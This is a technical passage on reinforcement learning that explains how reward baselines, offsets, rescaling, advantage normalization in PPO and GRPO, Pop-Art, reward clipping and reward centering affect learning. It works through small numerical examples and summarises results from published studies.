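In Chung and colleagues' simplest example, the better move gives a reward of 1, the worse move gives 0, and the baseline is fixed at −1. Subtracting the baseline turns these rewards into 2 and 1, so this is the one-step version of the two-move game. They ran it 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy settled on the worse move in 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs, from the smallest step size to the largest. They also proved that with any fixed baseline below 0, the agent has some chance of choosing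 the worse move forever.

An offset greatly increases that chance. Suppose the natural-gradient agent starts at equal probabilities with a step size of 0.1. The chance that it never goes right is the product of its probabilities of going left at every step, which is about 0.2% for rewards of 1 and 2 and about 43% for rewards of 11 and 12. With any baseline between the two rewards, the chance is zero, because going either way then makes right more likely.

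A three-move example separates the two explanations more clearly. The rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy starts with about a 0.6% chance of choosing the best move. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, and then each try of the second-best move makes that move more likely. Chung and colleagues proved that the policy can then converge to the wrong move. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 gives the gradient estimate a higher variance, but every sample makes the best move more likely, and the policy converges to it with probability 1.

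An experiment tested whether this carries over to games with many states, using a maze of 10 by 10 squares divided into four rooms. Two nearby goals were worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest was worth 1. In results averaged over 50 runs, the agents with the lowest baseline, 1 below b*, got stuck on policies that reached no goal. Agents with higher baselines tended to earn more, but didn't fully converge to the best policy in the time available. This evidence is only experimental, and the agents had exact move values that a real learner would have to estimate.

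### How fast a policy commits

In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei and colleagues (2023) measured commitment using the committal rate, which comes from earlier work by Mei and others. (Two of the 2023 researchers, Chung and Thomas, also worked on the study discussed earlier.) If the agent happens to sample the same move at every step, some total probability remains for all the other moves after t steps. The committal rate is the largest power κ for which t^κ times this remaining probability stays bounded.

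The critical value is κ = 1. If the leftover probability shrinks like 1/t, the agent is certain to try another move eventually, because the chances of doing so add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit. If it shrinks like 1/t², the chances add up to a finite total, and the agent may never try another move.

Without a baseline, and with positive rewards, the natural gradient makes the policy commit to one move exponentially fast, so κ is infinite. With the true state value as the baseline, κ is 1. As the policy becomes certain of one move, the difference between that move's reward and the state value approaches zero, so the updates shrink. An offset doesn't affect this, because it shifts the reward and the true state value equally.

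Mei and colleagues then proved that the natural gradient with this baseline reaches the best policy with probability 1. They also showed that its variance is unbounded with or without the baseline, because the update divides by probabilities that approach zero. So finite variance can't explain why the baseline works in this setting.

The guaranteed outcome can take a long time to reach. In a simulation with 20 moves and very noisy rewards, the best move gave an average reward of 0.97 and the second-best gave 0.95. The policy initially chose the second-best move 88% of the time and took about 8 million updates to move away from it.

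The theorems apply to narrower settings than the general claim that baselines control exploration:

| Source | Setting | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Two moves with rewards 1 and 0, natural gradient | Fixed, below 0 | May choose the worse move forever |
| Chung and colleagues | The same game and method | Less than 1 above or below b* | Converges to the best policy |
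| Chung and colleagues | Three moves, natural gradient | b*, or any value between the two highest rewards | May fail with b*, succeeds with the other |
| Mei and colleagues | One state, bounded noisy rewards, natural gradient | True state value | Loss relative to the best policy shrinks like 1/t |
| Mei and colleagues | Many states, exact move values, any state possible at the start | True state value | Loss shrinks like 1/t |

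For noisy rewards, the proof also uses a step size that depends on the true average rewards, which a learner doesn't know. Mei and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent has to estimate the baseline. That case matters most for an offset, because a critic that hasn't yet adjusted to a positive offset sets the baseline too low, just when the policy is easiest to push in the wrong direction.

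### What noise still explains

Variance still matters, but these results show that other things do too. REINFORCE doesn't divide by the move's probability, so its variance stays bounded. Chung and colleagues proved that REINFORCE converges to the best policy in the two-move case, although with a negative baseline they saw runs choose the wrong move almost every time for a long while. Suppose REINFORCE and the natural gradient both start at equal probabilities in the original game, with a step size of 0.1, and happen to go left 100 times in a row. REINFORCE still goes right about one time in ten, while the natural gradient goes right less than once in 40,000 moves.

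For REINFORCE, the noise limits how large a step is safe. A standard result guarantees that one update with step size α improves the expected reward by at least

α·|∇J|² − (L·α²/2)·E[|g|²]

where ∇J is the true gradient and L limits how quickly it can change. The guaranteed improvement is positive only if α is below 2·|∇J|²/(L·E[|g|²]). In the one-step game at equal probabilities, E[|g|²] is 0.625 for the original rewards and 33.125 after the shift. The largest step with guaranteed progress is therefore 53 times smaller in the shifted game. With the mean reward as the baseline, it is ten times larger than in the original game. This explains why someone who adds an offset and keeps the same step size can turn a working learner into an unstable one.

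*Zero Collapse* (2026) found a pattern that fits this explanation in tasks where the reward suddenly drops to zero past a threshold. With plain gradient steps and a learning rate of 0.00001, REINFORCE repeatedly fell out of the high-reward region, and a baseline greatly reduced these falls. With a learning rate ten times as high, some runs failed even with the baseline. With an optimizer that adapts its step size, the baseline made much less difference, and in one test all three runs per setting kept a high reward with or without it. An adaptive optimizer takes smaller steps when gradients are large, which hides some of the damage from an offset, but it can't recover the gradient's direction from noisy samples, so the agent may still learn slowly.

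Without a baseline, a positive offset therefore harms learning both by adding noise and by making the agent repeat moves it has already tried. A negative offset also adds noise, but it makes the agent try other moves. Optimistic starting values have a similar effect on Q-learning, and both effects have limits. With a very high baseline, the policy may keep moving away from good moves and never settle. For baselines 1 or more above b* in the two-move game, Chung and colleagues could prove only that the preference for the better move eventually exceeds any given level, not that it stays there.

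### When the data come from an older policy

The proof that the mean score is zero weights each score by the probability of the move under the current policy π. If an older policy μ chose the moves, the average is Σ μ(m | s)·∇ ln π(m | s), which is generally not zero. Adding a constant to every reward then changes the expected update and can change the policy that learning ends with.

Suppose an old policy in the one-step two-move game went left and right equally often. REINFORCE now trains a new policy on those moves without correcting for the difference between the two policies. If the new policy goes right with probability p, the score averages 0.5 − p over the old data. Adding c to both rewards adds c·(0.5 − p) to the expected update, so a positive c pulls the new policy towards the old one. With positive rewards and no baseline, the expected update is zero when the odds of right against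 left equal the old odds times the ratio of the right reward to the left reward.

| Rewards for left, right | Final probability of right | Rounds to reach 90% with fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 67% | 4 |
| 11, 12 | 52% | 26 |

The last column assumes that the agent trains until its policy stops changing, collects new data with that policy, and repeats. The offset slows learning over repeated rounds, but within a single round it prevents the agent from learning the best policy, no matter how small the step size is or how many samples the agent has.

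This pull towards old behaviour is the same as imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy recorded moves. Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times an imitation term to the expected update. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and Cao and colleagues both derive this for language model training, where a question is the starting state, an answer is a sequence of moves, and the training program often reuses answers from an earlier version of the model.

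In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) treat the baseline as a setting to tune and lower it on purpose. They prove that the new policy improves on the old one when the baseline is below the old policy's expected reward. They reason that an agent has less to learn from another policy's failures, which it might never have produced itself. The 67% in the table is one such improvement, since the baseline of 0 is below the old average reward of 1.5.

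Shifting rewards down carries a separate risk when learning from old data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux et al., 2025) considers rewards of 1 and −1. The positive examples pull the new policy towards the old one, which it can reach, while the negative examples push it to make the sampled moves ever less likely, without limit. In the two-move game with 3 subtracted, the rewards are −2 and −1. If the new policy's probability of going right has drifted below 1/3, the expected update on the old data drives it towards zero. With data from the current policy, the expected update would always favour right.

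One remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each sample by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This restores the zero average, so a shift again affects only the noise. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), the minimum-variance baseline then depends on the weights as well as the squared scores. The weight for a whole game is the product of one ratio per move, and its variance typically grows exponentially with the length of the game. PPO instead uses each move's ratio separately and ignores samples whose ratio has already moved too far in the favoured direction. A shift can change which samples PPO ignores, which also changes the expected update.

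Old data can also protect against an offset if the designer controls how the agent collects them. Chung and colleagues proved that in a one-state game, the natural gradient with importance weights converges to the best policy for any bounded baseline if the sampling policy keeps trying every move often enough, for example by giving each move a fixed minimum probability. A finite offset then can't keep the learner stuck on a poor move, although a large one still slows learning.

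Cao and colleagues found an alternative that avoids importance weights. Their objective penalizes moving away from a reference policy. At the best policy for this objective, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every answer that the reference policy could give. Subtracting the group's mean then leaves zero for all of them, so training stops at the best policy even with old data. A constant added to all the rewards cancels in the group mean, but with a fixed baseline it would leave an imitation term at the best policy. The proof requires that a given move in a given state always leads to the same next state. This holds when a model writes text one word at a time, but not in a game with dice.

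They also show that deliberately lowering the baseline slightly can help when the old data cover only some ways of playing. The learned policy is then guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, whereas their guarantee without the reduction requires data that cover every policy under consideration. The reduction in their proof shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions, so the proof does not support a large fixed offset.

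## Normalizing advantages and rescaling rewards

A baseline that adapts to the rewards removes an added constant but does not change their scale. Multiplying every reward by a positive number a keeps the best policy the same, even in games that can end early. It also multiplies every return, value and advantage by a, so policy-gradient updates are a times as large and squared value errors are a² times as large. Normalizing the advantages removes both the shift and the rescaling from the policy's updates, but it can have side effects that depend on which advantages the program normalizes together.

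### When a rescaling is only a change of step size

REINFORCE multiplies the return by the step size α, so multiplying every reward by a has the same effect as multiplying α by a. In the two-move game with α = 0.001, sampling the move to the right once raises that move's probability from 50% to about 54%. If both rewards are multiplied by 10, the probability rises to 82% instead. Dividing α by 10 brings it back to about 54%, and the whole run is then identical to the original if it uses the same random numbers. This also works with a baseline if the baseline is multiplied by a too, as an average of past returns would be.

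A Q-learner with a table can keep the same step size when every reward is multiplied by a positive constant *a*. Its TD errors become *a* times as large, but so do the values it has to reach. If all estimates start at 0, they stay exactly *a* times the size they would have been without rescaling, so the same move has the largest estimate at each step. This no longer holds if the designer uses nonzero starting values and forgets to multiply them by *a*. Softmax exploration also changes the learner's behavior, because it becomes less random as the differences between estimates grow.

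For a neural network, no single step size exactly compensates for the rescaling. In the last layer, the gradient grows by a factor of a, and the weights have to grow by about the same factor, so the old step size is still right. In earlier layers, the gradient is the error multiplied by the last layer's weights. Once those weights have grown, the gradient is about a² times as large, although the earlier layers don't need to change any more than before.

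Adam, the optimizer in many deep learning programs, removes much of this problem. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it changes the weight by

α · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient by a multiplies both m and √v by a, which cancels. The cancellation fails when ε isn't small compared with the gradients. *Return-based Scaling* (2021), a study of normalization on Atari games, used ε = 0.001. With that setting, a steady gradient of 0.01 produces a step of 0.91·α, but if the rewards are divided by 100, the step is only 0.09·α.

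The same study found that Adam seemed to cancel out much of the difference in scale between games. Agents trained with plain gradient descent performed about as badly as random play at every learning rate tried, so the study couldn't measure how much scale matters without Adam.

Some effects of a rescaling survive Adam:

- **Gradient clipping.** Many programs shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit before passing it to Adam. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the gradients of different batches have lengths between 0.1 and 0.4. None of them is shortened. With rewards ten times as large, the lengths run from 1 to 4 and the program cuts them all to 0.5, so a batch that used to count four times as much as another now counts the same.
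- **Shared layers.** If the actor and critic share layers, the program usually adds the policy loss to a weighted value loss. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the policy loss 10 times as large and the value loss 100 times. Adam rescales the combined gradient, so the policy has less influence on the shared layers. Dividing the value loss's weight by a restores the balance between the losses, or by a² if the program normalizes the advantages.
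- **A scale that changes during training.** Adam's averages take time to adjust, so it cancels a constant factor better than a varying one.

If the objective also includes a fixed-weight entropy bonus for random play or a fixed-weight KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the scale of the rewards affects which policy is best.

### How normalization removes shift and scale

Normalization takes a set of returns or advantages, subtracts their mean μ, and divides by their standard deviation σ:

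normalized x = (x − μ) / (σ + ε)

For example, suppose four games give rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 1, and a designer multiplies them by 10 and adds 100.

| | Original | Times 10, plus 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 110, 120, 120, 110 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 115 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 5 |
| Normalized | −1, 1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |

The normalized values stay the same when each reward r becomes a·r + c, for any a above zero and any c. The mean becomes a·μ + c and the standard deviation becomes a·σ, so subtracting the mean removes c and dividing by the standard deviation removes a. (Programs that divide by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation get ±0.87 instead of ±1, again in both columns.) *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives the same result and notes that it is exact only for ε = 0. Scaling the rewards down until σ is no larger than ε shrinks the normalized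 values by half or more.

Normalization can't undo a reward shift that has changed which policy is best. In the undiscounted maze, adding 2 to the reward on every step changed the returns for the near and far exits from −2 and −5 to 2 and 5. Normalizing each pair gives 1 and −1 before the shift and −1 and 1 after it, so the agent still learns to take the longer route.

### Batches and groups

PPO programs commonly normalize advantages over a batch, which may contain thousands of moves from many different states. The program uses the critic to compute an advantage for each move, then subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The division only changes the length of that batch's update, because every move has the same divisor.

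Normalizing advantages protects the actor but not the critic, which still has to learn the unnormalized returns. This may partly explain why PPO lost a median of 38% of its performance when Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models, has no critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and a checker scores them. The program normalizes each score by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then uses the result as the advantage for every word of that answer. Subtracting the mean is equivalent to using an ordinary baseline, up to a constant factor. The division differs from PPO's because each prompt has its own standard deviation.

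Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that normalizing each question separately, unlike normalizing over a whole batch, gives questions different weights. They called this a question-level difficulty bias and proposed a version without the division by the standard deviation, named Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right").

### The costs of dividing by a group's own spread

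Rescaling is safe only if it multiplies every reward by the same number. GRPO in effect multiplies each prompt's rewards by 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model solves a prompt with probability p, then σ is √(p·(1 − p)) for a large group. A gain in p is therefore multiplied by 2 on a prompt the model solves half the time, and by about 4.6 on a prompt it solves 5% of the time.

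This changes how training trades off success on one prompt against success on another. Suppose an update would raise the success rate on one prompt from 50% to 56% and lower it on another from 5% to 1%. The average success rate would rise from 27.5% to 28.5%. With large groups, GRPO instead maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p), where p is the success rate on a prompt. The update would lower that average from 1.01 to 0.95. If the model can learn to solve every prompt, training on either objective ends at the same policy, and only the intermediate policies differ.

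*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when k of a group's G answers are correct, one GRPO update equals σ times the difference between the average scores (gradient directions) of the correct and the wrong answers, where σ = √(k·(G − k))/G. Without the division by σ, the factor is σ². GRPO therefore still learns most from evenly split groups, but the division gives lopsided groups more relative weight.

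They applied this to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. The shift is smaller because most groups on very hard or very easy problems give no gradient. For example, if the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers fail in about two groups out of three.

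When all the rewards in a group are equal, each one minus the mean is 0, and neither method learns anything from the group. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of Big-Math groups would be wasted with eight answers per prompt, and 17% with 64. A method called DAPO discards such groups and samples new ones. Another approach adds artificial wrong answers to a group of correct ones. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives that adding one reward of 0 to a group of eight correct answers gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33, and that adding more zeros raises it. But according to the paper, a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance.

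Groups whose rewards are almost equal can do more harm than groups whose rewards are exactly equal. Suppose seven of eight answers have the same reward and the eighth scores 0.01 more. *Many Right Answers* calculates that the eighth receives an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. If the 0.01 is measurement noise, the model receives a full-strength update in a random direction. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation of 0.5 would give the eighth answer an advantage of about 0.02.

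The division also hides very large errors in the rewards. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1), or 2.65 for eight answers, but that one wrong reward affects every advantage in the group. If four answers earn 1 and four earn 0, the advantages are 1 and −1. If a faulty checker gives one of the correct answers 1000, that answer's advantage is 2.65, while the other three correct answers get −0.376 and the wrong ones −0.379. Training then pushes the model away from those three correct answers almost as hard as from the wrong ones.

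### When luck makes the worse move look better

In games of chance, dividing by the standard deviation can change which move the agent learns to prefer. Suppose a safe move always gives 1, and a gamble gives 3 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise. The gamble is better because it averages 1.2. But if the agent plays two games from the same position, subtracts the pair's mean reward and divides by the pair's standard deviation, the higher reward becomes 1 and the lower becomes −1. When the pair contains one move of each kind, the safe move gets the higher reward 60% of the time, so training favours the worse move. Subtracting the mean without dividing favours the gamble, because it wins less often but by a larger margin.

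The problem shrinks in larger groups, where a single reward has little effect on the standard deviation. It can't occur when every reward is 0 or 1, because a success always gets a higher advantage than a failure, so the move that succeeds more often has the higher expected advantage.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, also point out that dividing a pair's advantages keeps only their sign. They mainly study rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for being different. With these rewards, even subtracting the group's mean changes the objective, because an answer affects the rewards it is compared with. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus for variety. A formula predicts the mix of options at which training stops if the advantages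 aren't divided. No such formula exists when they are, but the trained policies came within 0.01 per option of a numerical prediction at group sizes of four and eight. This confirms that the normalized update has its own predictable stopping point for this type of reward, though most games don't use it.

### The case for keeping the division

The best argument for dividing by each prompt's standard deviation is that it adapts the step size. A learner can safely take larger steps where the gradient changes slowly. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified model that, close to the current policy, the rate at which a prompt's gradient changes is at most proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives larger steps to prompts where this limit is lower. Their guarantee for GRPO is better than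 the one for updates without this division whenever the average standard deviation is below 0.4. The GRPO guarantee assumes exact gradients, a single correct answer per question and no interference between prompts' gradients.

Several studies have compared the options directly. The figures below are success rates in percent.

| Source | Model and task | Group's own σ | Batch-wide σ | No division |
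|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder GSM8K problems | 87.1 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| Ge and colleagues | Same model, level 2 MATH problems | 58.3 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| Ge and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH training problems | 85.9 | 85.4 | 86.1 |
| Bay and Yearick | 6,000 simulated prompts, hardest quarter | 99 | | 88 |

In the two tests with the 1.5B model, dividing by the group's own standard deviation worked best. However, each figure averages only three runs, and on GSM8K the runs of a single method typically differed by more than a point. Ge and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best without the division, so the comparison wasn't biased towards GRPO. With the 7B model, which could already solve 68% of the training problems, the differences disappeared. In a single run on harder problems, dividing by the group's standard deviation again did best, scoring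 about 2 points higher than dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation and about 6 higher than not dividing.

Bay and Yearick's simulation is weaker evidence because every prompt had a separate parameter, so learning one prompt couldn't interfere with learning another. Part of the gap may come from step size, since σ never exceeds 0.5 for these rewards and dividing by it at least doubles each update.

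Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both sides in *RAGEN-2*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on puzzles and games, with 16 attempts at each of eight prompts per round. On prompts where the rewards barely varied, the task gradient stayed substantial but contained almost no useful information, which fits the concern about noise. They also divided prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate model on each. Performance fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. But removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, didn't help. GRPO and Dr. GRPO both peaked at 12.1% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. On FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice, GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO only 23.2%.

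The FrozenLake gap may arise because the training objective can also contain KL and entropy terms. Wang and colleagues found that the gradient from these terms was about equally strong on all prompts. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, removing the division makes the reward's gradient 4.6 times weaker but leaves the gradient from the other terms as strong as before. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their own remedy, training only on prompts with high reward variance, raised GRPO's result on Sokoban by 9 points but lowered it on FrozenLake by 3.

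Liu and colleagues' own test of Dr. GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation either, because they also removed GRPO's division by answer length. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems, Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers than GRPO, with about the same reasoning performance. Removing the division by length explains the shorter answers better than removing the standard deviation does, since dividing by length makes GRPO penalize long wrong answers less.

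How much the division matters depends mainly on the rewards. Ge and colleagues calculate that with rewards of 0 and 1 and eight answers per prompt, the divisor can make one usable prompt count at most 1.5 times as much as another. The adaptive step size and the difficulty bias are therefore both modest in this common setting, and keeping the division is reasonable. With graded or noisy scores there is no such limit, as the difference of 0.01 showed. A batch-wide standard deviation is safer for these scores because it still removes the scale of the rewards without magnifying tiny differences. Many methods keep the division by default. For example, *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) normalizes in the GRPO style and leaves a test without the division to future work.

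### Rescaling what the critic learns

Advantage normalization does not rescale the critic's targets, which can be of any size. Pop-Art, a method from *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), normalizes those targets. It keeps a running mean μ and scale σ of the targets and trains the network's output g to match (target − μ)/σ. The value estimate is σ·g + μ.

Updating μ and σ would normally change the critic's estimates. Suppose μ is 100, σ is 20 and the network outputs 0.5 for a state, so the estimate is 110. If μ and σ change to 105 and 25, the same output would give an estimate of 117.5, although the critic has learned nothing about this state. Pop-Art therefore multiplies the last layer's weights and bias by 20/25, then subtracts 5/25 from the bias. The output becomes 0.2 and the estimate stays at 110.

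The statistics have to change slowly enough to be stable. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), which trained single agents on many tasks, moved them 0.03% of the way toward their new values on each update, so they take about 2,300 updates to reflect half of a change in level. It also kept σ between 0.0001 and 1,000,000 to avoid numerical problems.

Pop-Art handles rescaling more completely than shifts. It preserves the critic's value estimates when it changes μ, so raising μ doesn't correct an estimate that is too low. The critic still has to learn the new level from its TD errors, and with one-step targets those contain only a fraction 1 − γ of an error that all states share. Pop-Art can speed this up when the optimizer is Adam, which limits how far the normalized output moves per update. With σ = 100, a given change in that output moves the value estimate 100 times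 as far as it would without Pop-Art.

A simpler method divides every reward by a running standard deviation of the discounted returns, without changing the network. The program usually keeps a discounted sum of the rewards so far and measures how much this sum varies. The division cancels a rescaling of the rewards but handles an added constant badly, because the sum starts each episode at zero and climbs towards its usual level, which increases the measured standard deviation.

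The table shows this for the two-move game, cut into 200-step episodes, with γ = 0.99 and an agent that moves at random.

| Rewards for left, right | Spread of the running sum | Rewards after division | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 36 | 0.028, 0.055 | 0.028 |
| 10, 20 | 363 | 0.028, 0.055 | 0.028 |
| 11, 12 | 277 | 0.040, 0.043 | 0.004 |

Adding 10 to both rewards makes the gap between the moves nearly eight times smaller after the division. The offset also remains, because the method never subtracts a mean. The best policy stays the same in an episode of fixed length, but any fixed entropy bonus is now larger relative to the gap.

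### Clipping rewards to their sign

The original DQN agents for Atari used a cruder method, clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. For whole-number scores, this keeps only the sign. Clipping makes error sizes similar across games, so the same learning rate can be used for all of them, and it doesn't require running statistics.

Unlike rescaling, clipping can change the best policy. Suppose a never-ending game lets the agent either collect a coin worth 1 on every step or spend ten steps reaching a chest worth 100, with no reward along the way. Chests are the better choice because they average 10 per step, while coins average 1. If rewards are clipped so that a chest is worth 1, chests average 0.1 per step and the best policy is to collect coins.

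No positive affine transformation could do this, because keeping 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 requires c = 0 and a = 1, which leaves the chest at 100.

Clipping also makes the choice of zero point affect the task, which it otherwise wouldn't in a game that never ends. In the two-move game, the rewards of 1 and 2 both become 1, so the agent has nothing to learn. Subtracting 1.5 first turns them into −0.5 and 0.5, which are within the limits, so clipping doesn't change them. If the program adds 10 before clipping, all rewards above −9 become 1, and a move that loses 5 points gets the same reward as one that wins 5. A designer who clips rewards therefore has to choose the zero point first, or set the clipping limit high enough that ordinary rewards never reach it.

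## Centering rewards on their running average

Normalizing advantages keeps an added constant out of the policy's updates, but the critic still has to learn it. Q-learning has no separate policy update, so the constant goes straight into its estimates. Reward centering addresses this by keeping a running estimate of the average reward per step, written R̄, and subtracting it from every reward before the program learns from it.

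In a continuing task, each value has a shared part, r(π)/(1 − γ), where r(π) is the policy's average reward per step, and a part that depends on the state. When the running average R̄ equals r(π), subtracting it from every reward removes the shared part. In the two-move game, an agent that always goes right earns 2 per step. Subtracting 2 changes the rewards to −1 for left and 0 for right, and the Q values from 199 and 200 to −1 and 0. If the designer adds 10 to both rewards, the average rises to 12, and the centered rewards and values stay the same.

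The agent doesn't know the average in advance. Naik and colleagues give two ways to estimate it.

### A running mean of the rewards

The simpler procedure, called simple centering, does the following after each move:

1. It takes the reward r and the new state s′.
2. It computes the TD error from the centered reward: δ = (r − R̄) + γ·V(s′) − V(s).
3. It updates the value: V(s) ← V(s) + α·δ.
4. It moves R̄ a fraction β of the way to the new reward: R̄ ← R̄ + β·(r − R̄).

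Centering works with almost any learner and needs only one extra number, the running average R̄. It saves time because when a constant c is added to every reward, R̄ only has to change by c, whereas without centering the values would have to change by c/(1 − γ).

Suppose a game has one state and one move that always gives a reward of 10, with γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, and the value estimate and the running average R̄ both start at 0. Without centering, the estimate must rise to 1000. With centering, the correct value is 0, but R̄ takes time to reach 10, and until it does, part of each reward is still added to the estimate. The estimate rises to about 78 after 255 steps and then slowly falls back toward 0.

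Naik and colleagues recommend two refinements that prevent this leak. The first is to use a larger β at the start, so that the first reward completely replaces the initial R̄. The second is to update R̄ before the values and then recompute the TD error. In the example, R̄ becomes 10 after the first reward, so the TD error is 0 and the value never changes.

With both refinements, simple centering cancels an added constant exactly. The first reward sets R̄ higher by c, every later update keeps it higher by c, and r − R̄ is the same as without the constant. The learner therefore makes the same moves if it uses the same random numbers. (A negative shift meant to encourage exploration cancels too, so a designer who wants optimism has to raise the starting values instead.)

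### Data from another policy

A running mean estimates the average reward of the policy that chose the moves. A Q-learner, however, estimates the value of each move assuming it always takes the best move afterward, even though it sometimes moves at random.

If R̄ is too low by k, every centered reward is too high by k and every value is too high by k/(1 − γ). In the two-move game, an agent that goes right but makes a random move a tenth of the time earns 1.95 per step instead of 2. Its R̄ is 0.05 too low, which adds 5 to every value at γ = 0.99. If it moves completely at random, R̄ settles at 1.5 and the values are 50 too high.

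An added constant raises both policies' average rewards equally, so simple centering eventually removes all of it, even with another policy's data. The remaining error comes from the difference between the two averages, which the constant doesn't change and which is small when the agent rarely makes random moves. With a table, a wrong R̄ doesn't prevent convergence, since ordinary Q-learning is the same method with R̄ fixed at 0.

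Importance weighting can't fully correct the mean. Naik and colleagues' first test task shows why. It has seven states in a row and two moves, left and right. Going right from the right end gives a reward of 7, going left from the left end gives 1, and both return the agent to the middle. All other rewards are 0. A policy that goes left and right equally often earns 0.25 per step.

Suppose the data instead come from a policy that goes right 70% of the time. Its rewards average about 0.73. Weighting each reward by the ratio of the two policies' move probabilities lowers this to about 0.52, which is still twice the correct average. The weights correct for how often the agent goes right in each state, but not for how much time it spends near the right end.

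### An estimate driven by the TD error

Value-based centering updates R̄ with the TD error instead. For Q-learning with a table, each step after a move is:

1. Compute δ = r − R̄ + γ·max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, m).
2. Update the value: Q(s, m) ← Q(s, m) + α·δ.
3. Update the average: R̄ ← R̄ + η·α·δ.

The number η sets how fast R̄ changes relative to the values. The TD error uses the best move in the next state, so it is based on the policy the agent is learning about, whichever policy supplies the data. To evaluate a fixed policy from another policy's data, the program multiplies both updates by the importance weight. The other policy must have some chance of making every move that the evaluated policy can make.

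Reward centering comes from methods that maximize the average reward without discounting. These methods need an estimate of the average reward to keep their values finite. In 2021, Wan, Naik and Sutton showed that the TD error can be used to learn this estimate from data collected by a different policy. Naik and colleagues later applied the same update to discounted learning.

Their convergence proof relies on relative Q-learning, a family of methods that Devraj and Meyn published in 2021. Relative Q-learning subtracts κ times a weighted average of the current Q estimates from every reward. According to Naik and colleagues, Devraj and Meyn proved that this subtraction can greatly reduce the experience needed, but left open how to choose κ and the weights. Value-based centering with a table is the member of this family that weights all entries equally and sets κ to η times the number of entries.

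### How much of the offset it removes

Suppose the table has n entries and everything starts at 0. Each update adds α·δ to one entry and η·α·δ to R̄, so at every moment

R̄ = η · (sum of all estimates)

Once learning has converged, the estimates are the optimal values for rewards of r − R̄:

Q(s, m) = q(s, m) − R̄/(1 − γ)

Here q(s, m) is the optimal value under the uncentered rewards. Write q̄ for its average over the table. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

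R̄ = η·n·[q̄ − R̄/(1 − γ)]

and solving for R̄ gives

R̄ = F·(1 − γ)·q̄, with F = η·n/(1 − γ + η·n)

Adding c to every reward raises q̄ by c/(1 − γ) and therefore R̄ by F·c. So value-based centering removes the fraction F of c, leaving every value c/(1 − γ + η·n) higher. For the two-move game with γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, F is about 95%.

| | Original rewards | 10 added |
|---|---|---|
| Q(left), Q(right) without centering | 199, 200 | 1199, 1200 |
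| Final R̄ | 1.90 | 11.42 |
| Q(left), Q(right) with centering | 9, 10 | 56.6, 57.6 |

Naik and colleagues' rule of thumb is to make η·n much larger than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, an η·n of 0.01 removes half of the constant, 0.1 removes 91% and 1 removes 99%. In a table with 1,000 entries, an η of 0.001 is enough to remove 99% of it.

The rule comes from a special case in which the best policy makes every move in every state equally often. In that case, (1 − γ)·q̄ equals the best policy's average reward, and R̄ settles at F times that average. In most games the table also contains states that a good player rarely visits, so R̄ can settle above or below the true average. R̄ still absorbs the fraction F of an added constant when the assumption of equal frequency fails.

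If R̄ starts at a guess R̄₀ instead of 0, it converges to (1 − F)·R̄₀ + F·(1 − γ)·q̄. A good guess therefore helps most when η·n is small.

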